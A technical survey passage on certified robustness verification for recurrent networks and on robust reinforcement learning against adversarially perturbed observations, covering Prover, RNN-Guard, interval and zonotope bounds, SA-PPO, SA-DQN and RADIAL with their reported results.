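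$$F \le k + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \cdot x_t \le k + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(g_t \cdot x_t^0 + \varepsilon \|g_t\|_1\big)$$

Here $x_t^0$ is the original input at step $t$, $k$ is a constant, and $g_t$ holds the slopes that the substitution has accumulated. The last term is the most that an attacker can add by changing every coordinate by up to ε. The lower bound works the same way, and the certificate test is the same as with interval bounds. If two units copy the same input, their formulas cancel when subtracted, so the difference between the units is exactly zero, whereas interval arithmetic left a range.

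### The products in an LSTM

An LSTM updates a memory $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$ by

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t)\odot c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t)\odot\tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t)\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

In these formulas, $f_t$, $i_t$, $o_t$ and $g_t$ are linear functions of the current input and the previous hidden state. The function $\sigma$ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so each $\sigma$ acts as a gate that controls how much of the quantity it multiplies passes through. Verification is difficult because every term multiplies two uncertain quantities. The verifier therefore needs planes above and below a surface, whereas for a simpler network it needs only lines above and below a curve. The surface $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ slopes upwards in $x$ when $y$ is positive and downwards when $y$ is negative. It is neither convex nor concave, and no closed formula gives the best planes.

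Prover, the verifier from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), finds good planes by sampling. It picks 100 points in the rectangle of possible $(x, y)$ values and uses linear programming to find the plane that lies below the surface at all of those points with the smallest total gap. This plane might still cut through the surface between the samples, so Prover computes the most it rises above the surface exactly, by checking the corners and the points where the derivatives vanish, and lowers the plane by that amount. It finds the upper plane the same way, with the directions reversed.

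The best plane for a single gate may not be the best for the whole network, so Prover also draws samples from four triangles within the rectangle. This gives up to five valid planes for each bound. Prover then uses gradient descent to find the weighted average of these planes that most improves the final result. Any weighted average of valid bounds is also valid, so the bound holds even if the weights are poorly chosen, though it may be loose.

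Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with one LSTM cell whose input lies between -1.2 and 1.2. The cell classifies correctly if its second output exceeds its first. With one plane per bound, Prover can show only that the second output minus the first is at least -0.11, which is too low to certify the cell. The averaged planes raise this lower bound to 0.01, which is enough to certify it.

They also tested Prover on LSTMs that read handwritten digits in slices, allowing every slice to change by up to 0.01. Prover certified 91% of the correctly classified digits when the image was split into four slices and 63% when it was split into seven, although the two networks were about equally accurate on clean digits. In a separate test that perturbed one slice at a time, Prover could only certify smaller perturbations for early slices than for later ones, because the approximation errors from early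 slices pass through all the later steps.

### Why bounds loosen with length

One cause is that a straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one. A loose bound at one step widens the range to be approximated at the next, which makes the lines and planes there looser too.

Another cause appears even when the network is entirely linear. Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers, each off by up to 0.1, and every step rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves lengths, so the true error keeps its size. The possible errors form a square, which is tilted after the first step. Interval arithmetic stores only a range for each number, which amounts to an upright box, and the smallest upright box around the tilted square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. The verifier then has to enclose the rotated box again at every step, so after ten steps the box is $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$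 times as wide as at the start, which allows errors of up to 3.2. The true square has by then turned through 450 degrees and is upright again, with errors of at most 0.1.

This is the wrapping effect, and for a rotation by an angle $\theta$ the box grows by a factor of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$ per step. This growth can outweigh a network's tendency to shrink past errors. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15% at every step. If each new input may be off by ε, the true error never exceeds about 4.7ε, but the box grows by 20% per step and after 50 steps allows errors of more than 22,000ε.

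### Attacks on one frame and on many

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks by how many frames, or items of the sequence, they change. A one-frame attacker picks one of the $T$ frames and changes it by up to ε, while a multi-frame attacker may change every frame by up to ε. If $S^{(t)}$ is the set of permitted versions of frame $t$, the one-frame attacker can choose from roughly $|S^{(1)}| + \dots + |S^{(T)}|$ sequences and the multi-frame attacker from $|S^{(1)}| \times \dots \times |S^{(T)}|$. A certificate against the multi-frame attacker also covers the one-frame attacker, but not the other way round. In the one-number model with $w = 0.9$, changing a single input by 0.1 moves the final state by at most 0.1, while changing all 50 inputs by 0.1 can move it by almost 1.0.

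Zhang and colleagues present RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against multi-frame attacks. This overstates the novelty of its certificates, since Ko and colleagues' formula already sums over every frame, and Prover's 91% and 63% figures are for an attacker who changes all the slices. RNN-Guard's larger contribution is training networks against multi-frame attacks.

RNN-Guard's bounds start from a zonotope, which describes uncertainty as a centre plus a sum of shared error terms:

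$$\alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

Rotating the state only rotates the vectors $\alpha_i$, so the wrapping effect does not arise. Nonlinear functions still make the bounds less precise. The verifier encloses tanh between two parallel lines and adds the gap between them as a new error term. Near the ends of the input range, the lines can go beyond any value that tanh takes on that range. RNN-Guard therefore also keeps a plain box with the exact minimum and maximum, and uses whichever bound is tighter. For a 32-unit LSTM trained with the method, this raised the share of film reviews certified from 6.8% to 14.8% without taking more time. For gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, the gain was at most about one point.

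### What certified training buys

RNN-Guard trains on an overestimate of the worst loss within the budget, rather than the underestimate that PGD training uses. It passes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, takes the largest loss over the resulting set of outputs, and adds this to the ordinary loss. This trains the network to be accurate and to have tight bounds.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 32 and 64 units on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, Yelp reviews and a set of toxic comments. The attacker could change each coordinate of every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, by 0.03, or by 0.05 for the toxic comments. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the 32-unit networks. The automated attack searches over combinations of attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network. It ran out of time on Yelp.

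| Data and network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Under the automated attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, basic recurrent | PGD | 73.4 | 67.0 | 29.5 | 49.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, basic recurrent | RNN-Guard | 67.6 | 65.7 | 61.4 | 65.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | PGD | 76.0 | 62.1 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | RNN-Guard | 73.9 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| Toxic comments, basic recurrent | PGD | 88.3 | 82.7 | 26.4 | 38.4 |
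| Toxic comments, basic recurrent | RNN-Guard | 87.1 | 78.6 | 36.6 | 76.4 |
| Yelp, LSTM | PGD | 76.4 | 71.4 | – | 29.6 |
| Yelp, LSTM | RNN-Guard | 72.4 | 68.5 | – | 66.4 |

A network's true accuracy under the worst permitted attack lies between its certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack. For the film-review LSTM trained with PGD, the certificate gives a lower bound of 0.7% and the PGD test an upper bound of 62.1%. With RNN-Guard training, the bounds are 65.3% and 67.6%. Adversarial training still did better against PGD on eight of the twelve networks in the study, so RNN-Guard's main advantage is that its robustness is easier to establish.

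On film reviews, this training lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points for the basic recurrent networks and by 0.9 to 1.7 points for the LSTMs and GRUs, compared with ordinary training. On Yelp the loss was 6 to 8 points. The training is also very slow. One pass through the film reviews took 58 minutes for the 32-unit LSTM, compared with two and a half minutes for PGD training and nine seconds for ordinary training.

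Zhang and colleagues conclude from the automated attack that adversarial training is vulnerable to adaptive attackers and RNN-Guard is much less so. But the attack results conflict with the certificates. Accuracy under attack should not be lower than certified accuracy at the same budget, but it is for all eight RNN-Guard networks that the tool attacked, and by 40 points for the smaller toxic-comment network. Two of the PGD-trained networks show the same conflict. Either the attack exceeded the stated budget, the two tests used different settings, or the certificates contain an error. Until the cause is known, these results cannot show how much PGD overestimates the robustness of adversarial training, and the certified figures need an independent check.

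The certificates also do not directly apply to attackers who edit text. A certificate covers a word substitution only if no coordinate of the embedding changes by more than the budget.

### Tighter bounds for networks trained in other ways

Other researchers have worked on the verifier without changing the training. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) jointly choose the planes above and below each gate product to minimise the volume and surface area between them. On a digit-reading LSTM with seven slices and a perturbation budget of 0.012, their verifier certified 53% of images, compared with 14% for the one-plane version of Prover and 7% for RNN-Guard's bounds. RNN-Guard's high certified accuracy therefore depends heavily on training networks that suit its bounds. The new verifier's advantage over Prover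 almost disappeared when both combined several planes per gate.

A verifier can also split a hard problem into easier ones. If a ReLU's input lies between -0.04 and 0.09, the ReLU may be off or on, and a linear bound has to allow for both. Splitting the range at zero gives two cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. The original input is certified if the verifier succeeds in both cases. In a recurrent network, a split at an early step also tightens the bounds at every later step. But $n$ splits can produce $2^n$ cases, so the verifier must choose carefully which units to split.

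In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) rank the units at every step by their estimated influence on the correct class's score. They then split the five highest-ranked units whose ranges cross zero, in chronological order. For the smooth functions in an LSTM, they look for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines.

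They tested 50 inputs for each network, raising the budget in increments of 0.001 until the bounds of Ko and colleagues failed, and then checked whether splitting could certify the input at that budget. For 64-unit ReLU networks reading CIFAR-10 images as sequences, splitting succeeded on 32 of 50 inputs at 8 steps but only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. For networks of the same size reading pen strokes 45 steps long, it succeeded on 3 of 50. For LSTMs with 8 units, successes fell from 38 of 49 at two steps to 15 of 50 at seven. These counts show how often splitting helps but not by how much, since a success may add as little as 0.001 to the certified budget.

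Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) directly compare certified and empirical robustness in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. They ran a more general splitting method, with up to five minutes per image, on Prover's seven-slice LSTM at a budget of 0.01. It certified 84 of 100 digits, compared with 63 for Prover. PGD fooled the network on 2 digits, and the remaining 14 were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Most of the improvement over Prover came from better linear bounds, which certified 82 digits before any splitting.

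### Sequences with no fixed length

All of these verifiers work on a sequence of known length and need more computation as the sequence gets longer. A language model may read a context of any length, part of which may come from an attacker. Interval bounds suit this setting because they need only the current box, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. Xie and Alanwar asked which recurrences keep such bounds useful at any context length.

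Interval bounds work best when the recurrence multiplies each number in the state by its own factor between 0 and 1 and never mixes the numbers. Mamba works this way, and so does minGRU, a simplified gated network whose gates do not depend on the hidden state. The bounds may be loose within a step, because the verifier has to bound factors that depend on the input, but the recurrence adds no further looseness because nothing rotates and the box does not wrap. On ten trained models of this kind, the overestimate of an attack's effect stayed roughly level as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. Across these lengths it was 500 to 178,000 times the true effect, but only about twice the true effect in models with certified training. A recurrence that suits interval bounds is not necessarily robust, as Mamba's results under attack showed.

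State space models with complex-valued factors, such as S5, rotate their state. In two trained models of this type, interval bounds overflowed on almost every document once the context reached 1,024 tokens. Replacing each interval box with a disk, which looks the same after any rotation, kept the bounds finite for infinitely long contexts. This certified 89% of documents for one model and 93.5% for the other, but only for a perturbation budget of $10^{-8}$.

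LSTMs and ordinary GRUs are even harder to certify because their gates depend on the hidden state. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM in which the effect of every error dies out, yet the interval bounds on its hidden state settle at a width of at least 0.94, however small the perturbation. In their trained LSTMs and GRUs, interval bounds could not certify robustness to any change in a token 128 or more steps before the output. Zonotopes certified robustness to changes further back in the sequence but required more computation.

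Certified training on sequences of limited length can miss errors that build up over longer ones. For example, if a state updates by $h_t = a h_{t-1} + (1-a)x_t$ and every input is off by up to 0.1, the error after $n$ steps is at most $0.1(1-a^n)$. With $a = 0.9999$, this bound is only 0.005 after 512 tokens, but it approaches 0.1 as the context grows. Training on 512-token documents can therefore reduce the robust loss by making the network slower to respond, without reducing the error that eventually builds up.

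To prevent this, Xie and Alanwar trained with a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a chosen stretch of context, and capped how long the state could retain information. Their models were small two-layer film-review classifiers, and the attacker could swap words for near-synonyms. The minGRU models averaged 83.7% clean accuracy and had certificates for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews, only 2.8 points below the share certified with no added context. For Mamba, two of three training runs fell below 78% clean accuracy.

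The cap makes the task easier by making the models retain less of earlier input. If 4,096 neutral tokens followed a review, no detectable trace of the review remained. The certificate also does not cover arbitrary text. The capped minGRU models had certificates on 75.7% of reviews when the context could be any sequence of one repeated neutral token, but on none when it could be any mixture of eight chosen tokens.

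### When the output changes the next input

Each of these certificates assumes the original inputs are fixed and only the attacker changes them. That assumption fails for a driving policy, whose steering affects later camera frames. Suppose a certificate guarantees that an attack within the budget can shift the car sideways by at most 2 centimetres per frame. After 50 frames the car may be a metre from where it would have been. The view from there can differ from the original frames by far more than ε, even before the attacker alters it, so a certificate computed around those frames no longer applies.

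If the network chooses from a few discrete actions, a certificate can sometimes hold despite this feedback. In a deterministic environment, a proof that the attacker cannot change the action at any step also proves that the attacker cannot change the true inputs. But the proof must succeed at every step, whereas the certificates for text and digits cover only one final answer. After the first step where the proof fails, the agent may enter states that the verifier has not examined.

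Most actions also have no correct label. Ko and colleagues limited their method to classifiers because a mistake is hard to define in other tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that their definition of robustness does not carry over directly to sequence prediction or translation. A useful guarantee for a policy therefore has to bound its total reward, including on runs where the attacker changes some actions.

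## Penalising action changes under perturbed observations: SA-PPO and SA-DQN

Naive adversarial training can ruin a policy instead of making it more robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling. They trained its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that runs the current policy and then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They put Hopper's 11 sensor readings on a common scale and let the attacker change each one by up to 0.075.

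Ordinary PPO training gave a natural return of 3,168. The natural return fell to 174 when the attacker was active on half of the training steps, and to 6 when it was active on every step. At the same two attack rates, the return for the two-legged Walker2d fell from 4,620 to -11 and -113, and the return for Humanoid, a full-body robot with 376 readings, fell from 5,271 to 234 and 141.

### Why naive adversarial training failed

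Unlike an image classifier, a policy collects its own training data. If an attack makes Hopper fall after a few steps, the policy therefore has hardly any successful hopping to learn from. A similar problem occurs in Schott and colleagues' grid world.

It helps if the agent learns the task first. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) began their attacks when agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Pong had almost finished learning. The agents' scores dropped and then recovered when the attacker changed 20% or 40% of the observations. At 80% or 100%, the scores did not recover before the experiments ended.

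The attack that Zhang and colleagues used in PPO training was also poorly targeted. PPO learns a "critic" $V(s)$, which estimates the return from state $s$ but not the value of each possible action. The attack searched for the false observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. A low value means that $\hat s$ would be a bad state, but the policy's response to $\hat s$ may be harmless in the true state. Against the ordinary Walker2d policy, this attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while a better attack lowered it to 914.

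The attack's weakness explains why training against it gives little protection, but not why that training also ruined the natural return. One likely reason is that the false observations depend on the critic, which keeps changing during training, so the policy has to learn from observations that are a poor and shifting guide to the true state. The attack is better founded against DDPG, an algorithm for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, because DDPG learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Even so, attacking every training step lowered DDPG's natural return on Hopper from 3,302 to 973, and its return under the strongest attack from 606 to 24.

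The PPO figures come from one agent per setting, trained with hyperparameters chosen for ordinary PPO, so the exact numbers mean little. Adversarial training might still work with a better attack or a gentler schedule.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). For each state $s$, it adds to the ordinary decision process a set $B(s)$ of every observation the attacker may show the agent. In their experiments, $B(s)$ contains all observations within ε of $s$ in every coordinate. The attacker is a fixed rule $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from this set. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, and the environment transitions from the true state $s$. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, which has fixed probabilities, the attacker picks whichever observation does the most damage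 to this particular policy.

For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the worst attacker satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The attacker faces an ordinary decision process whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the negative of the agent's. In principle, reinforcement learning can therefore find the worst attacker.

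Finding the best policy is harder because the worst attack depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

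| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no attack) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing under attack. When the agent is in state 1, the attacker shows it state 2, so the agent stays. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the attacker shows it state 1, so the agent moves. The same method defeats every deterministic policy that uses both actions. An agent that chooses at random is unaffected because it ignores what it sees, and no deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states. In an ordinary decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good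 as any random one.

No policy in this example is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay regardless of what it sees, since the attacker can show it anything. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1. Later work identified conditions under which an optimal robust policy exists.

These results cover only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might do better, and one does in the example if the agent can see its true rewards. The agent stays for one step and checks whether it received a reward. If it did, it keeps staying. If not, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then stays in state 2. This policy gives a return of 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other states, whatever observations the attacker shows.

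### A bound on the lost return

To get a training method out of this, Zhang and colleagues bounded the damage an attacker can do by how much the attacker can change the policy's actions. They measured the change by total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their theorem states that

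$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. If γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 in size and the attacker can change the action distribution by at most 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 198. Returns in this setting lie between -100 and 100, so no two can differ by more than 200.

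The proof also contains a small error. It drops a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The corrected constant is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which raises the permitted loss to exactly 200 and leaves no guarantee. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require the action distribution to change by no more than 0.0005.

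The square comes from two time horizons. With γ = 0.99, the attacker has roughly 100 steps on which to change an action, and each changed action can affect rewards for roughly 100 more. A tighter proof could at most roughly halve the bound. Suppose the right action earns 1 at each step, but a single wrong action changes the reward to -1 for the rest of the episode. An attacker who causes the wrong action with 1% probability at each step then lowers the return from 100 to about -0.5. Better guarantees would need to use facts about the particular environment, such as how easily the agent recovers from a mistake.

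The theorem gives a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution. In practice, the penalty sums these changes over the states the agent visits instead of taking the largest change over all states. Andam and colleagues proved that the corrected bound still holds with an average over the states the policy visits without an attacker, which brings the theory closer to the method.

### From the bound to a training penalty

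For a robot, PPO usually represents the policy as a Gaussian distribution over actions. A neural network computes its mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. Total variation is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues bounded it using another measure of difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}},\qquad D_{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

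If there is one action with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the mean by 0.1, the divergence is 0.005 and the total variation is at most 0.05. The penalty is the worst divergence at each visited state, summed over the batch:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}=\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

SA-PPO minimises the usual PPO loss plus $\kappa\,\mathcal R_{\text{PPO}}$, where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty closely resembles TRADES, which penalises changes in a classifier's outputs under perturbed inputs. During training, the agent acts on true observations, and perturbed observations appear only in the penalty. The agent can therefore learn to hop without interference, which naive adversarial training prevented. The perturbation budget starts at zero and grows to its full value over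 the first three-quarters of training.

Any policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero, as the random and always-stay policies do in the three-state example. A $\kappa$ that is too large therefore rewards an agent for not reacting to its surroundings. The best $\kappa$ varies by task: *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library that combines the penalty with a learned attacker, uses 0.3 for Hopper and Walker2d but 0.03 for HalfCheetah, another simulated runner.

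DDPG's policy is deterministic, so the total variation between the distributions for two different actions is at its maximum, however close the actions are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding Gaussian noise to the actions, which makes the total variation roughly proportional to the distance between them. SA-DDPG penalises the largest such distance that an observation perturbation within the budget can cause.

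A deep Q-network (DQN), the usual choice for Atari games, estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each of a few actions and takes the one with the highest value, $a^*$. Total variation is then 0 if the attack leaves the choice unchanged and 1 if it does not. This gives no gradient to follow, so SA-DQN uses the margin between the chosen action and its best rival:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

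The penalty has no further effect once $a^*$ leads every other action by $c$ for every permitted observation. It resembles robust classification with $a^*$ as the label, except that the label is the network's own current choice. If that choice is poor, the penalty makes the agent choose it more consistently.

### Two ways to find the worst observation

Computing the penalty means finding the worst $\hat s$ for every state in the batch. Plain gradient ascent from the true state cannot start for PPO. The difference between $\mu(\hat s)$ and $\mu(s)$ is smallest, namely zero, when $\hat s = s$, so the gradient there is zero too. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics gets round this by adding random noise $\xi$ to every step:

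$$\hat s_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(\hat s_k+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal R_s(\hat s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal R_s$ is the penalty at state $s$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta$ controls the amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps. Like PGD, the search may miss the worst observation, so it can underestimate the penalty. They used PGD itself for SA-DQN, whose gradient is not zero at the true state.

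The other solver uses convex relaxation, the family of methods behind the linear bounds on recurrent networks, to compute an upper bound on the penalty. Minimising this bound pushes down the penalty for every permitted observation, including ones a gradient search would miss. But if the bound is loose, training also penalises changes that no attacker could cause. The extra computation was modest for the robots, whose policy networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units, but larger for Atari. Ordinary DQN training took about 15 hours on one graphics card, while SA-DQN took 40 hours with gradient search and 50 hours with convex relaxation.

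### The MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks

To test the robots, Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that do not need the critic from training. One of them, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, uses Langevin dynamics to find the observation that changes the action distribution most. SA-PPO's penalty minimises the same change, so testing SA-PPO with MAD is like testing a PGD-trained classifier with PGD.

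Robust Sarsa estimates which actions will do the most long-term harm. The attacker watches the finished policy at work and trains a new value network on its states, actions and rewards by minimising

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each value match the reward $r_i$ plus the discounted value of the next state and action. The second keeps the value from changing sharply when the action changes within a small neighbourhood $B(a_i)$. The attacker then follows the gradient of $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ to find an observation that makes the policy take a harmful action in the true state $s$. This corrects the flaw in the attack used for naive PPO training.

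The second sum matters because a value network with erratic gradients gives the attacker useless directions. Without it, the attack lowered the ordinary Hopper policy's return only to 2,757, while the full version lowered it to 779. On Humanoid, the simpler version lowered the return further, to 716 rather than 1,036, so a careful test should include both.

### Results on simulated robots

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The budget was 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. The last column shows the lowest average return under any of five attacks: random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and a combination of MAD and Robust Sarsa.

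| Robot and training | No attack | Under MAD | Lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Hopper, naive (half the steps) | 174 | 42 | 42 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (Langevin) | 3,523 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d, naive (half the steps) | -11 | -11 | -12 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (Langevin) | 4,912 | 4,756 | 2,468 |
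| Walker2d, SA-PPO (convex) | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 884 |
| Humanoid, naive (half the steps) | 234 | 148 | 98 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (Langevin) | 6,624 | 6,586 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (convex) | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,690 |

SA-PPO with either solver raised the lowest return over the five attacks on every robot, with little or no loss of natural return. On Humanoid, natural return rose by about a quarter with the Langevin solver. Because PPO results vary a lot between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each robot. The median SA-PPO agent was more robust on all three, and the gain in natural return on Humanoid remained.

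SA-PPO's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. The convex version loses 7% of its Hopper return under MAD but 67% under the strongest attack. Training had limited how far each action could move, but small changes at the right moments still made the robot fall. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) lists SA-PPO among the methods that treat each state separately and so ignore effects that build up over an episode. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning later lowered SA-PPO's returns further.

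The Langevin solver gave more robust policies than convex relaxation on all three robots, even though it offers no guarantee about the penalty. This may be because the convex bounds are loose. With DDPG, neither solver was consistently better. On an inverted pendulum balancing task, the strongest attack lowered ordinary DDPG's return from 1,000 to 92. Under that attack, SA-DDPG still returned 1,000 with convex relaxation but only 423 with Langevin dynamics. On Ant, a four-legged robot, ordinary DDPG's return under attack was 142, and SA-DDPG raised it to 1,820 with convex relaxation and 2,007 with Langevin dynamics.

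### Results on Atari games

The Atari attack used ten-step PGD to try to change the agent's action, with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel. The table shows the score without the attack, then with it. Naive training attacked half of the frames. The scores for ordinary DQN on RoadRunner come from tests in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

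| Game | DQN | Naive training | SA-DQN (PGD) | SA-DQN (convex) | Actions certified, SA-DQN (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / -21 | 10 / -21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 34 / 24 | 30 / 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

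Convex relaxation was clearly better, and raising the number of attack steps to 50 made no real difference. The last column gives the share of steps on which the bounds prove that no permitted perturbation could change the action. In Pong this was every step, so the final score is also certified, though only for the starting conditions in the test. In RoadRunner more than half of the steps had no proof. The agent may have several possible actions at each of these steps, and ten such steps with two actions each already give 1,024 possible games to check.

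The high scores under PGD may also overstate robustness, because an attack that changes the agent's action doesn't necessarily lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a harsher test, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which at each step takes the action the agent rates lowest among those the bounds cannot rule out. In their tests on RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD and 0 under Greedy Worst-Case Reward. The bounds may fail to rule out actions that no perturbation could produce, so the true worst-case score could be anywhere between the two.

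Another reason for caution about the PGD test is that an undefended agent can do well on it. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one with a different algorithm, A3C. Under the same attack, it scored 31,040 on RoadRunner, down from 34,420 without the attack, and kept a perfect score on Pong. They attribute this partly to its network architecture and partly to its more random training, which may have taught it to recover from occasional wrong actions.

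### RADIAL penalises harmful changes more

The SA penalties treat all changes of action alike, even when the new action is just as good. RADIAL, proposed by Oikarinen and colleagues, gives more weight to harmful changes. It trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss calculated from interval bounds on the network's outputs.

For PPO, the adversarial loss is an upper bound on the training loss under any permitted perturbation. An action's advantage is an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. RADIAL assumes that the attacker gives good actions their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. Training then raises those lowest probabilities and lowers the highest ones. The advantage includes the later effects of an action, but only as they would be without further attacks.

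For DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible values of different actions:

$$\sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot\max\big\{0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\big\}$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ is each alternative action, and $Q_{\text{diff}}(y)$ is the amount by which $a$ is better than $y$, or zero if it is not. The bars mark the highest and lowest values possible under attack. If $a$ is worth 10, an alternative is worth 6, and the attacker can shift either value by 3, the alternative could appear to be worth as much as 9 and $a$ as little as 7. The penalty is then 4 × (9 − 7 + 2) = 16. If the alternative is worth 9.9 instead, the ranges overlap much more, but the penalty is only about 0.6 because choosing the alternative would hardly matter.

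Andam and colleagues later connected the two approaches. They showed that the gap between a PPO policy's normal and worst-case returns is at most

$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{TV}\big]$$

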